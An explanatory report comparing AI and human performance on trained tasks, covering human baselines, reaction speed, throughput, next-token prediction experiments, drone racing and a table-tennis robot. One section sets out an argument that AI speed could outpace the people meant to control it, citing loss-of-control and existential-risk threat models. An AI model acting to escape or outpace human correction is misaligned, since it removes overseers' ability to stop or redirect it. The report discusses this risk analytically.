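# Whether AI systems already exceed people on the tasks they are trained for, and what their speed means for the risk of losing control

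## What it means to exceed people at a task, and the kinds of speed

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Both programs were *narrow systems*, which do one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have since put most of their effort into *general systems*, which can attempt most kinds of intellectual task. Familiar examples are large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs read and write text and can use tools such as a web browser. People increasingly run them as *agents*, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input between them.

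People disagree about how far AI systems exceed human performance and whether the systems' speed could leave humans unable to control them. This is partly because "better than people" and "faster than people" can each mean several things. For example, a program can beat an average adult but lose to an expert, or react faster than a person but take longer to finish the task.

### Objective, task and ability

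Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, layers of simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as running the network on many examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes, so that it does better. This requires an exact measure of performance, called the *training objective*, which training raises or lowers.

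A language model's main objective is to predict the next *token* (a word or part of one) with as little error as possible. The model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3. Training adjusts billions of weights to reduce the average penalty.

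In Go, the training objective matches the task people care about, because a program that trains by playing against itself is rewarded for winning. Language models are trained to predict the next token, but people want correct answers and working code from them. When people get these, they tend to infer an ability, such as understanding or reasoning, that they would credit to a person who gave the same answers.

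That inference can be badly wrong. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) collects cases from the testing of language systems. One common test gives the system two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second. BERT, an early language model from Google, reached what looked like near-human accuracy, largely by picking up on surface cues. When researchers built test items in which those cues pointed to the wrong answer, its accuracy fell to chance or below. Some systems did well without seeing the first sentence, because the people who wrote the items tended to use words like "not" when they needed a contradiction. In another test, a question-answering model called BART scored 76% on questions that overlapped with its training data, and under 2% where neither the question nor the answer had appeared there.

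BERT and BART are weak systems by today's standards, but the same difficulty applies to stronger ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general capacity to reason. In this report, a *trained task* is one that developers optimised a system to score well on. Showing that a system exceeds people at its trained task is a meaningful result, but it doesn't establish what else the system can do.

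### What a fair comparison has to fix

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of specified people under specified conditions, but papers very often omit these details. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers introducing benchmarks in which a system answers questions about pictures. Fifty-two of the papers gave no human score, and only one of the 101 mentioned a time limit for the people who took the test.

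Kang and colleagues tested how much this matters by having people answer 960 questions from ten such benchmarks under four viewing conditions. They cut each question to two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| How people saw the picture | When they saw the question | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| For 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| For 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
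| At their own pace | After the picture | 75.8% |
| At their own pace | Before and after | 81.0% |

They also ran 20 AI models on the same questions. Thirteen of the models beat the people who had only a glimpse. Six beat the people who knew the question and took their time. Nothing about the models changed between those two counts. Kang and colleagues recommend the slower condition as the standard, since it best matches how the models themselves take the test, and that makes six the more informative number. (The 20 models are a mixed group, several of them small or old, so neither count shows where the best current systems stand.)

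Even the slower condition limited people in ways that had little to do with intelligence. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people scored 60.6% in this condition, while the published human score is 98.95%. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the published one covers the full benchmark with its original answer options. Still, participants saw each image at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see.

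Whether an AI exceeds people also depends on which people it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. It would report the percentage of those people a system outperforms, which is more informative than "above average". Game benchmarks use other baselines, several of which *VISTA* (2026) describes. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it, so it excludes anyone who gave up. GameWorld uses two human players, a novice and one who had studied the rules and practised the controls.

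Champions are the most impressive opponents for an AI system to beat, but they are champions only relative to other people. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess for a human being but not compared with the best computers.

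Experts can also be easy to beat. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) is about predicting A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and compares the results. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience running such tests tried to predict the results of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and a majority vote among them was right on 24 of the 50, so a system could beat these experts with almost no skill.

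Practice and incentives also affect the comparison. SuperGLUE was a popular set of ten English comprehension tasks, and by 2023 the best systems had passed the human baseline on six of them. Declerck and colleagues found that people had answered only 100 questions on one task, while the systems answered all 3,245, and that people were paid an average of $3.60 an hour on another. The answer keys also contained errors. One passage calls shower gel an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marks the statement "washing your hair with shower gel is bad" as true. A careful reader is marked wrong on that question, while a system trained on similar questions can learn the key's quirks. Declerck and colleagues concluded that neither the systems nor people had been shown to be better.

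*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the subject. It paid each for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading and gave them the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI. At least two people attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. Beating this baseline is much stronger evidence that an AI exceeds people at the task than beating unmotivated crowdworkers would be.

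Whether the people an AI is compared with should have AI tools depends on the purpose of the comparison. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, give the example of a self-driving car. To judge whether the car is safe enough, it makes sense to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is who would otherwise be driving. Readers can judge such choices only if the testers disclose them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, therefore calls for testers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, and any differences between their test and the AI's.

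*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) tries to define "human level" more rigorously by grading each question according to the share p of the world's population able to answer it. The question's level is −log_B p, so with B = 10, a question that one person in a hundred could answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the paper uses a language model to extrapolate from the groups for which results exist. Its best method predicted known results from subgroups well, but the world figures remain estimates.

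### The kinds of speed

*Reaction latency* is the time from an event to the system's response. If a driver going 100 km/h takes one second to hit the brake, the car travels about 28 metres before it begins to slow. With a system that responds in a tenth of a second, it travels less than 3 metres. The braking distance after that is the same in both cases.

*Throughput* is how much a system does per unit of time. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 4,500 words a minute, at about three words to four tokens. A person would need an hour to type that much at 75 words a minute, and 18 minutes to read it at 250 words a minute.

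*Completion time* runs from the start of a task to a finished result. An agent with high throughput can still take a long time to finish, because it can spend hours writing quickly while following the wrong approach. Suppose a job takes a person two hours and an agent 20 minutes, a sixfold gain before review. If a person must spend 30 minutes checking each result and redo the whole job for one result in four, the average time is 80 minutes: 20 for the agent's work, 30 for checking and an average of 30 for redoing. The gain shrinks to 1.5 times. This *speed-up after review* is the figure that matters to an employer. *GDPval* (2025), which compares the work of AI models with that of industry professionals, covers quality and cost as well as speed for much the same reason.

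The *time horizon*, a popular measure of what agents can do, is the length of task at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. The evaluation group METR estimates time horizons for new models. In METR (2026), a note on the limits of the method, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. This means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person that long, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for almost five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as a measure of difficulty and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people.

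*Parallel copies* are instances of one system running at once. If a firm has 1,000 documents to check and each takes six minutes, one copy needs 100 hours and 1,000 copies need six minutes. But if each step of a job depends on the one before, 1,000 copies will finish it no sooner than one. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, accordingly counts speed, number and copyability as separate advantages.

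Each of these figures applies to a particular set-up. Burnell and colleagues point out that speed depends on hardware and network connections as well as on how a system approaches a problem. Better chips can therefore make a model faster without making it any cleverer.

Training also gives AI systems more practice than a person could get, an advantage that is easy to confuse with speed. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day for 60 years would read about 2.6 billion words. A training run on ten trillion tokens, or some 7.5 trillion words, covers more than 2,800 times as many. Fast computers make this much practice possible, but it takes place before a match or test begins, so a rule that slows the system down during play does not remove the advantage.

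### Performance and generality

How well a system does a task and how many tasks it can do are separate matters. The standard way of keeping them apart is a grid that Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2023 under the name "Levels of AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The rows of the grid give performance and the columns give generality. Above level 0, which is for software without AI, it looks like this:

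| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
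| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None |

AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. The percentiles are based only on people who have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent English speakers. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on *most* tasks, even if its scores on a handful are superhuman. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must pass.

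The last column is badly out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by early 2026 leading general systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in a range of subjects, but still failed at some basic tasks. Assigning such a system a single level hides how much its performance varies between tasks.

Some researchers criticize the division into two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) set out graded levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that systems do not come in just two sorts, narrow and general. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that people are general at all, since evolution fitted them to a small range of tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that human brains are extremely general, because with enough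 time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. The grid does not depend on who is right, because it uses people as a reference point, which requires only that their performance be measurable.

Autonomy is also distinct from capability. Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability makes it possible to let a system act alone, but that designers and users still decide whether to do so. For example, a person might use a superhuman chess program only as a training partner.

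### The argument in four steps

The argument that connects all this to the loss of human control runs as follows:

1. AI systems exceed people at the tasks they are trained for.
2. Part of that advantage is speed.
3. Developers are extending training to general, autonomous work.
4. General systems may therefore come to outpace the people who should control them.

The first step is about trained tasks, and whether it is true can depend on the baseline. In the second step, speed is part of the advantage, which leaves open how much would remain without it. The third step moves from the narrow column of the grid to the general one. Grace and Young (2024) make the same move in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* when they observe that people increasingly lose games to AI, and ask whether people would also lose to systems that were as good at dealing with the real world.

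AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, makes a related argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If events move fast enough, human involvement becomes negligible, and a future that nobody directs is likely to be bad by human standards. The argument covers possible speedups in the actions of AI systems, the development of new AI, the invention of other technologies such as weapons, and change in society at large. The four steps above concern the first of these, AI systems that act faster than the people whose work they take over.

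*Loss of control* here means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems whose actions matter to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. This definition includes cases in which the system does not outpace anyone, because people release a highly autonomous system on purpose.

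## Predicting the next word: people and language models on the same test

A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token, so the most direct way to check whether it exceeds people at its trained task is to have people predict next tokens too. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess English text one character at a time to estimate how predictable the language is. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) points out that developers now train large language models essentially to succeed at Shannon's game.

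In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues gave people and language models the same test of predicting the next token in ordinary web text. The people did worse than the models, even small ones that wrote badly. The work began as a side project of about three weeks, and the researchers first described it on the forum LessWrong. A journal published a revised version in 2024, after reviewers asked for extra analyses that softened some of the claims.

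### Log loss and perplexity

The average penalty that training reduces (−log₂ p bits for each token) is usually called *log loss*, and *perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of the log loss. Lower is better for both. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the penalties are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the log loss is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4. Choosing each time among four equally likely tokens would give the same perplexity.

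Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily. If a predictor gives a 10% chance to the token that then appears, the loss is 3.3 bits, and if it gives 1%, the loss is 6.6 bits. A good score therefore requires both a feel for language and *calibration*, which means that tokens given a 10% chance should appear about 10% of the time.

### Guessing the most likely token

In the first experiment, people guessed only the most likely next token, because they can't give a probability for each of some 50,000 possible tokens as a model does. Sixty people took part. Some were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where most of the work was done, and the rest came from a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. They earned $30 an hour. Each worked through a random passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and saw the correct token after every guess.

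The players averaged 29% accuracy over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights, scored 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, with fewer than a thousandth as many weights, still beat every player. Both models are now long outdated, so people fell behind on this task some time ago.

Some of the test text may have been in the models' training data. To see how much that mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues tested three of the models on passages from another collection, the Pile, some from its training portion and some held back from training. The smallest model got 48.1% on the training passages and 48.3% on the held-back ones, so memorisation probably explains very little of the models' accuracy. They also cite a neuroscience study by Goldstein and others in which the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time on a podcast transcript, compared with 36%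 for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

Naming the most likely next token is still a different task from the one models are trained on, which is to estimate the probability of each possible token. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes between the two, and a predictor can be good at the first without being good at the second. When people are tested by filling in the next word, known as a cloze test, each person gives one answer, and *Clozing the Gap* (2026) notes that such answers do not fully represent people's sense of which words are probable.

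### Estimating people's perplexity

The second experiment tried to measure the probabilities people assign to possible next tokens. Its 54 participants read the start of a web page, up to 120 tokens long, and then saw two candidates for the next token: the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. They estimated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. Nineteen people answered all 40 questions in a first set and 11 people answered all 80 in a second, for a total of 1,640 answers.

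Each answer gives a ratio. A player who says 80% considers one token four times as likely as the other. With enough ratios, the probability of the real token follows. Imagine a language with three tokens, and a player who thinks one wrong token is half as likely as the right one and the other a quarter as likely. The right token must then have a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57. In general, if h(x) is the probability that people give to token x, and y is the real token, then

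h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y), where r(x, y) = h(x)/h(y)

and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Doing this in full would take around 50,000 questions for every passage. The experimenters instead asked only about tokens that GPT-2 small proposed, which tend to be the likely ones. They divided each ratio by the probability of GPT-2 small proposing that token, so that rare proposals stood in for the many unlikely tokens nobody asked about. This technique is known as importance sampling. It also required the assumption that all the players shared the same probabilities, which the forum post calls "dubious".

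Another problem was that a player who thinks GPT-2's suggestions look just like real text should answer 50% every time, and the experimenters would then learn nothing about the player's own sense of the language. They therefore weighted the points so that players would do best by ignoring where the wrong token came from. This works only if players understand the scoring, and some found it confusing.

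People had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, and the ranking held when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random half of the players. But the size of the gap is unreliable. With only about ten samples per passage, the method understates perplexity, which makes people look better than they are. Poor calibration has the opposite effect. When the researchers rounded all the answers to a coarser scale, the models got much worse and the people barely changed, so the players were probably benefiting little from the finer scale.

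A commenter on the forum post *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* scored 747 points on the 40-question set, compared with −55 for a toy two-layer model, 755 for a 12-layer model and 866 for a 24-layer model. The commenter usually knew which token was more likely, and lost points mostly by failing to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance.

In the first version of the paper, Shlegeris and colleagues wrote that people were worse than even a two-layer model at giving calibrated estimates. Fabien Roger, who ran the perplexity experiment, later wrote on the forum that the original results were "slightly overstated" and no longer drew a clear conclusion about how people compare with GPT-2 small. Roger remained confident that people do much worse than the smallest models in practical use, such as one with 1.6 billion weights. This more modest claim is the better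 conclusion to draw from the study, and the first experiment supports it better than the second.

### How a poor writer can be a good predictor

People predict text less well than GPT-2, even though they write more coherently. A writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to put the right probability on all of them. One forum commenter listed near misses from the guessing game, in which the player guessed "deserved" where the text had "earned", and "drive" where it had "dedication". Either guess might have worked well in the text, but both were wrong predictions.

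A model can learn many small regularities of this kind, such as which of two synonyms a certain sort of website prefers, and still be unable to write a page of coherent argument. Shlegeris and colleagues observe that much of next-token prediction is guessing sentence structure and word choice, which has little use in most applications. Developers train models to do it anyway because the data is so cheap.

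Another commenter objected to calling such models superhuman "at language modeling" and compared them to a robot trained to imitate professional tennis players. Most people, the commenter argued, would say the robot had reached human level when it could play as well as a human, not when it could predict a professional's next muscle movement better than a human could, even if that was its training task. The researchers replied that they had set out to compare people and models on the training metric, and that the quality of the writing was a separate matter. Both sides are right, and they disagree mostly about what to call the result. The experiment shows that the models are better than people at the training objective, but GPT-2 shows that this can be very different from having a skill people want.

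### Whether the test was fair to people

The most obvious objection is that the players had little practice. When people call AlphaGo superhuman, they are comparing it with professionals who trained for years and rose to the top of a large field. Nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues answer that practice did not seem to help much. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses, over roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%, about the same as everyone else. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones. Five hours is not much practice, so this is an informed guess, but it seems a good one because the players would have had to nearly double their score to match GPT-3.

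People are also unused to working with tokens, which can be fragments of words, and a player has to know whether a space belongs to the token. The website blocked invalid entries, and the researchers left out the 6.3% of questions that players had no way of answering correctly, such as those where the next token was a line break. They then repeated the analysis using only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, which narrowed the gap considerably. The token format may therefore explain some of the original gap, although the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict unusually well. In the perplexity experiment, keeping only whole words did not change the conclusions.

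A more radical objection is that the game did not measure human prediction at all. One commenter argued that the brain learns language partly by predicting it, and that its language areas may predict very well without passing the results to conscious thought. On this view, the players had a harder task than the model because they had to read a screen, reason about probabilities and move a mouse, while the model received the text directly. A fair contest would put the model in a robot and make it play through the same screen.

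The reply was that by this standard a calculator isn't superhuman at arithmetic, because it receives its numbers directly instead of having to read or hear them. People use calculators anyway, because they care about the answer they get under normal conditions of use. The first commenter held that the comparison missed the point, because nobody wants next-token predictions for their own sake and the game is interesting only as a stand-in for abilities such as reading and writing.

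The calculator argument is persuasive about which system does better at the task in practical use, but it doesn't address the claim about what the brain can do internally. The first commenter supported that claim by reasoning that people were better than GPT-3 at a wide range of language tasks, so they must also have been better at the prediction underlying them. But this doesn't necessarily follow. As another commenter pointed out, people could be much better at understanding what a writer means and much worse at guessing the exact wording, which perplexity weights heavily.

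Reading times offer some evidence that does not depend on a game. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with how long readers spend on each word. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that models that predicted text better also used to match human reading times more closely, but that this relationship reversed around 2022. Newer models predict text better than readers appear to. For instance, they can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", and they can recall the exact words of a passage from many pages earlier. If the brain were unconsciously predicting as well as the best models, one would not expect the match to get worse as the models improved. The evidence is indirect, and Oh and Linzen describe the support for their explanation, that the models have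 superior memory, as preliminary.

### Where the human perplexity of 12 came from

Before these experiments, a presentation by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, which would mean people were well ahead. *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the 12, which was estimated without having anyone predict words.

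Shen and colleagues took the first eight words of 400 newspaper sentences and had two dozen models complete them. Then 288 people rated the results from "clearly unhuman" to "clearly human". A model's score was the number of sentences rated "clearly human" divided by the number rated "clearly unhuman". The best model had a perplexity of 33.6 and a score of 3.51, while the original sentences scored 7.95. The researchers fitted a curve to the models' results and extended it to a score of 7.95, which it reached at a perplexity of 12.

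The figure of 12 is an estimate of how well a model would have to predict for its sentences to pass as human. It doesn't measure how well people predict, and it comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. The same paper forecast that language models would need another 10 to 20 years of research to reach human performance.

### Shannon's game in 2026

Shannon's method avoids the calibration problem, because players only have to guess each character until they get it right. The researcher then works out the probabilities from q₁, the share of characters that people get on the first guess, q₂, the share they get on the second, and so on. The formula −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ gives an upper bound on the unpredictability of the text. Someone who needs one guess for half the characters, two for a quarter and three for the remaining quarter gets 1.5 bits per character.

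Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. According to the forum post, that corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 7 to 60 per token, which is better than the post's own players achieved. Shannon's players, his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, may have been more skilled or had more practice, and they were predicting different text.

For *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) ran the game with 184 volunteers in January 2026 and tested recent language models on the same news sentences. The sentences came from articles dated August 2025 or later, after the models' training data ended. Players saw the first 70 characters of a sentence and guessed from there. The models included Google's Gemma 3 family, which anyone can download.

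| Predictor | Bits per character (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| People, all sessions | 1.83 |
| People, best 50% of sessions | 1.38 |
| People, best 35% of sessions | 1.20 |
| People, best 20% of sessions | 0.90 |
| People, best 10% of sessions | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 0.72 |

Lavreniuk and colleagues use 1.20 as their main result because, they argue, many volunteers were not trying very hard. Even the smallest Gemma model beats that figure. The large human lead in the last human row is almost certainly not real. Sessions averaged only about 25 characters, so picking the best tenth mostly picks the luckiest, and nobody made a similar selection from the models' results. Some participants also reported that they could find the sentences online, and although the researchers threw out 30 suspiciously good sessions, they may have missed others.

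The people and the models also saw slightly different text, because only the models had the original capitals and punctuation. Even so, this study used a different language, a different method and newer models, and its results broadly agree with those of the 2022 experiments.

These short extracts may understate the models' lead. Scheibner and colleagues found that recent models predict English web text better the more of it they see, up to about 10,000 characters. Shannon thought, based on his results, that the benefit levelled off at around 100.

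### The part that speed played

Speed had almost nothing to do with these results. A model's probabilities don't depend on how fast its computer runs, and Shlegeris and colleagues describe no time limit for people and no points for quick answers. Players in the first experiment who made 500 guesses in five hours spent about 36 seconds on each, and hourly pay gave them no reason to rush. People in the second experiment spent about 15 seconds per question for a flat fee of $15, which may have encouraged some hurrying. The Ukrainian website slowed its players down with a short delay after each guess to stop them from mashing the keys.

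## Matches against expert players and pilots

Many people train for years at chess, Go, drone racing and table tennis, while hardly anyone practises predicting tokens. Rankings show who is best at each, and nobody wrote the basic rules to suit a machine.

A match measures how often one side beats the other under those rules, but matches tend to be short. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol in 2016. A program exactly as good as Lee would have done at least that well about 19% of the time, because 6 of the 32 possible sequences of five results contain four or more wins. Nobody today attributes AlphaGo's win to luck, mostly because it and its successors kept winning. A longer series gives stronger evidence. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that beat the two strongest human players of an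 online war game 189–67 and 32–18. "Superhuman" here means better than the best players but not unbeatable, since those two won about a quarter and over a third of their games, respectively.

The score also doesn't show why the winner won. One side may have reacted faster or judged the position better, or the other side may have crashed. Players have fractions of a second for each decision in drone racing and table tennis but time to think in Stratego and Go, so comparing results from the two groups helps to separate speed from skill.

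### A drone race in Abu Dhabi

In April 2025, some of the world's best drone pilots raced against autonomous drones in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. An autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) won, beating three world champions in a row (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *MonoRace*, 2026).

Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, had already beaten champion-level pilots in 2022, a result published in *Nature* in 2023. But Swift used a stereo camera, and its developers had trained part of its vision software with the help of a motion-capture system. In Abu Dhabi, independent organisers chose the hall, laid out the track and supplied the AI teams' drones. They allowed one camera and no outside positioning.

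On the Delft drone, a neural network picks out the racing gates in the camera image 90 times a second. Software then compares the corners of those gates with a map of the track and adds readings from motion sensors to estimate where the drone is and how it is moving. A second network uses that estimate to set the motors directly, 500 times a second.

This second network has three layers of 64 neurons, with about 8,000 connections between the layers, and runs on a small chip in the flight controller. It is far smaller than the language models in the token-guessing experiment, the smallest of which had 125 million weights. The team trained it in a simulator by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. They varied the simulated drone's physical properties, often by 40% or 50%, so that the controller would cope with the differences between the simulated drone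 and a real one.

Each race was two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres across. The organisers recorded these times for the Delft drone's three races:

| Round | Delft drone | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Vicent, no time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Killian, no time |
| Final | No time | Yuki, no time |

None of the three races has a recorded time for both sides, and the final has none for either, so the drone's speed has to be judged against the pilots' other races. Killian recorded 24.07 and 19.71 seconds and Yuki 23.06 and 20.74, so the drone's semi-final run was about three seconds quicker than the better pilot's best. (By the drone's own timing, its fastest run took 16.56 seconds.) That is a huge margin in a race this short, and much better evidence of superiority than the final, which shows almost nothing about speed. A pilot who has to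 make up three seconds also has good reason to take risks, which may be why the champions kept failing to post a time.

The Delft team trained several controllers for its drone, and the faster ones crashed more. Each was named after its fastest time in seconds, rounded down, so M16 could finish in just over 16 seconds. M17 completed five of its seven flights, and at that rate a drone would finish three races in a row only 36% of the time. Both crashes happened because hard turns pushed the accelerometers past their limit of 16 g. The team then had the software substitute predicted accelerations whenever that happened, and all three flights with the fix succeeded.

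The most reliable controller was M23, which finished 88.4% of 43 flights. Most of its failures came from hardware or development work. Its best time was slower than both Killian's and Yuki's. The Delft team had other controllers that could fly faster than champions, but these had flown too little for anyone to be sure how often they would finish.

It is hard to say how much of the win came from fast reactions. At its top speed of about 28 metres per second, the drone travels six and a half metres in the 230 milliseconds a person needs to respond, while its controller can go from no throttle to full throttle within two metres. But pilots who know a track plan their turns in advance rather than reacting to each one. The recorded times also started at the first gate, so a quick response to the starting signal didn't count towards them. Researchers can't tell from a race whether the machine won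 through finer control or a better line through the gates. To separate the two, they have to handicap the machine, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II.

### Ace and the tenfold advantage

Table tennis players spend the whole match trying to make their opponents miss, while a drone pilot can do little to make another drone miss a gate. In *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine could cope with such an opponent. They designed their robot, Ace, primarily for speed.

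Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, with an average error of 3 millimetres. Three more camera systems follow the ball with moving mirrors and measure its spin from the motion of its printed logo. A neural network chooses the arm's next movement every 32 milliseconds. The team trained this controller in simulation, one shot at a time. The controller earned some reward for getting close to the ball and more for returning it, with extra terms for qualities such as topspin.

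Ace takes about 20.2 milliseconds to start moving its arm after seeing the ball, while elite human players take about 232. In high-level play, shots are often less than half a second apart, so a person who waited to see the ball would lose nearly half of that time before starting to move, and Ace would lose about 4%.

In April 2025 Ace played five elite players, all with more than ten years of training, and two professionals from the Japanese league. The matches followed official rules with licensed umpires, except for one scoring rule taken from that league. Ace won three of the five matches against the elite players and seven of the 13 games. An evenly matched player would win at least three of five matches half the time, so these results only weakly support the word "outplaying" in the paper's title. Ace lost to both professionals, winning one of seven games.

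Ace's tenfold advantage in reaction time wasn't enough, partly because good players read their opponent's stance and racket and start to move early. Reaction latency doesn't measure this anticipation. The network that moved Ace's arm received the ball's recent path and spin and the state of the arm's joints, but nothing about the opponent's body. People therefore had a head start that partly made up for their slower reactions.

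Dürr and colleagues conclude that Ace won by returning the ball consistently. Its winning shots were no faster than its ordinary ones, whereas the people won points with shots that were faster and had more spin than their average. Ace's fastest shot left the racket at 16.4 metres per second, compared with 25.9 for the fastest human return. Ace returned shots of up to 14 metres per second at least about as reliably as the people did, but return rates for both dropped sharply above 16. Ace's consistency helps a lot against players who make mistakes, but less against professionals who can hit the ball past it.

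The team also replayed recorded shots to simulated versions of the robot. These returned fewer balls when the sensors took readings less often. They also performed worse when the controller made decisions twice as often, probably because longer chains of decisions are harder to learn from.

Within a year Ace was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists the results from February to April 2026 against eight professionals who were new to the robot. One of them, Shiomi, came back for a second session in March:

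| Player | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Best-of-three matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | Women's 195 | No | 100% |
| Shiomi, first session | Women's 32 | No | 75% |
| Ono | Men's 296 | No | 0% |
| Shiomi, second session | Women's 32 | No | 100% |
| Okano | Men's 179 | No | 100% |
| Kihara | Women's 13 | Yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | Yes | 33.3% |
| Igarashi | Men's 211 | Yes | 50% |
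| Hirano | Women's 5 | Yes | 100% |

The last four rows deserve the most weight because the sessions without outside umpires were Sony's own assessments. In those four, Ace won every match against two of the strongest women in the world and had mixed results against men with much lower rankings. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, because men with more power could break through its defence. The results fit her guess fairly well, though there were too few matches to establish a ranking.

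Reaction latency had very little to do with the improvement. Ace already had an enormous latency advantage when it was losing to professionals, and by the time it was beating them, ball detection had become only about 1.5 milliseconds faster, out of a total latency of roughly 20 milliseconds. Sony AI also gave the controller about twice as many weights, trained it on shots from professional matches, made the simulator's physics more accurate, fitted stronger motors and took more than four kilograms off the robot. They added a reward for anticipating the ball's flight and moving early to where the arm would meet it. These changes came together, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which mattered most.

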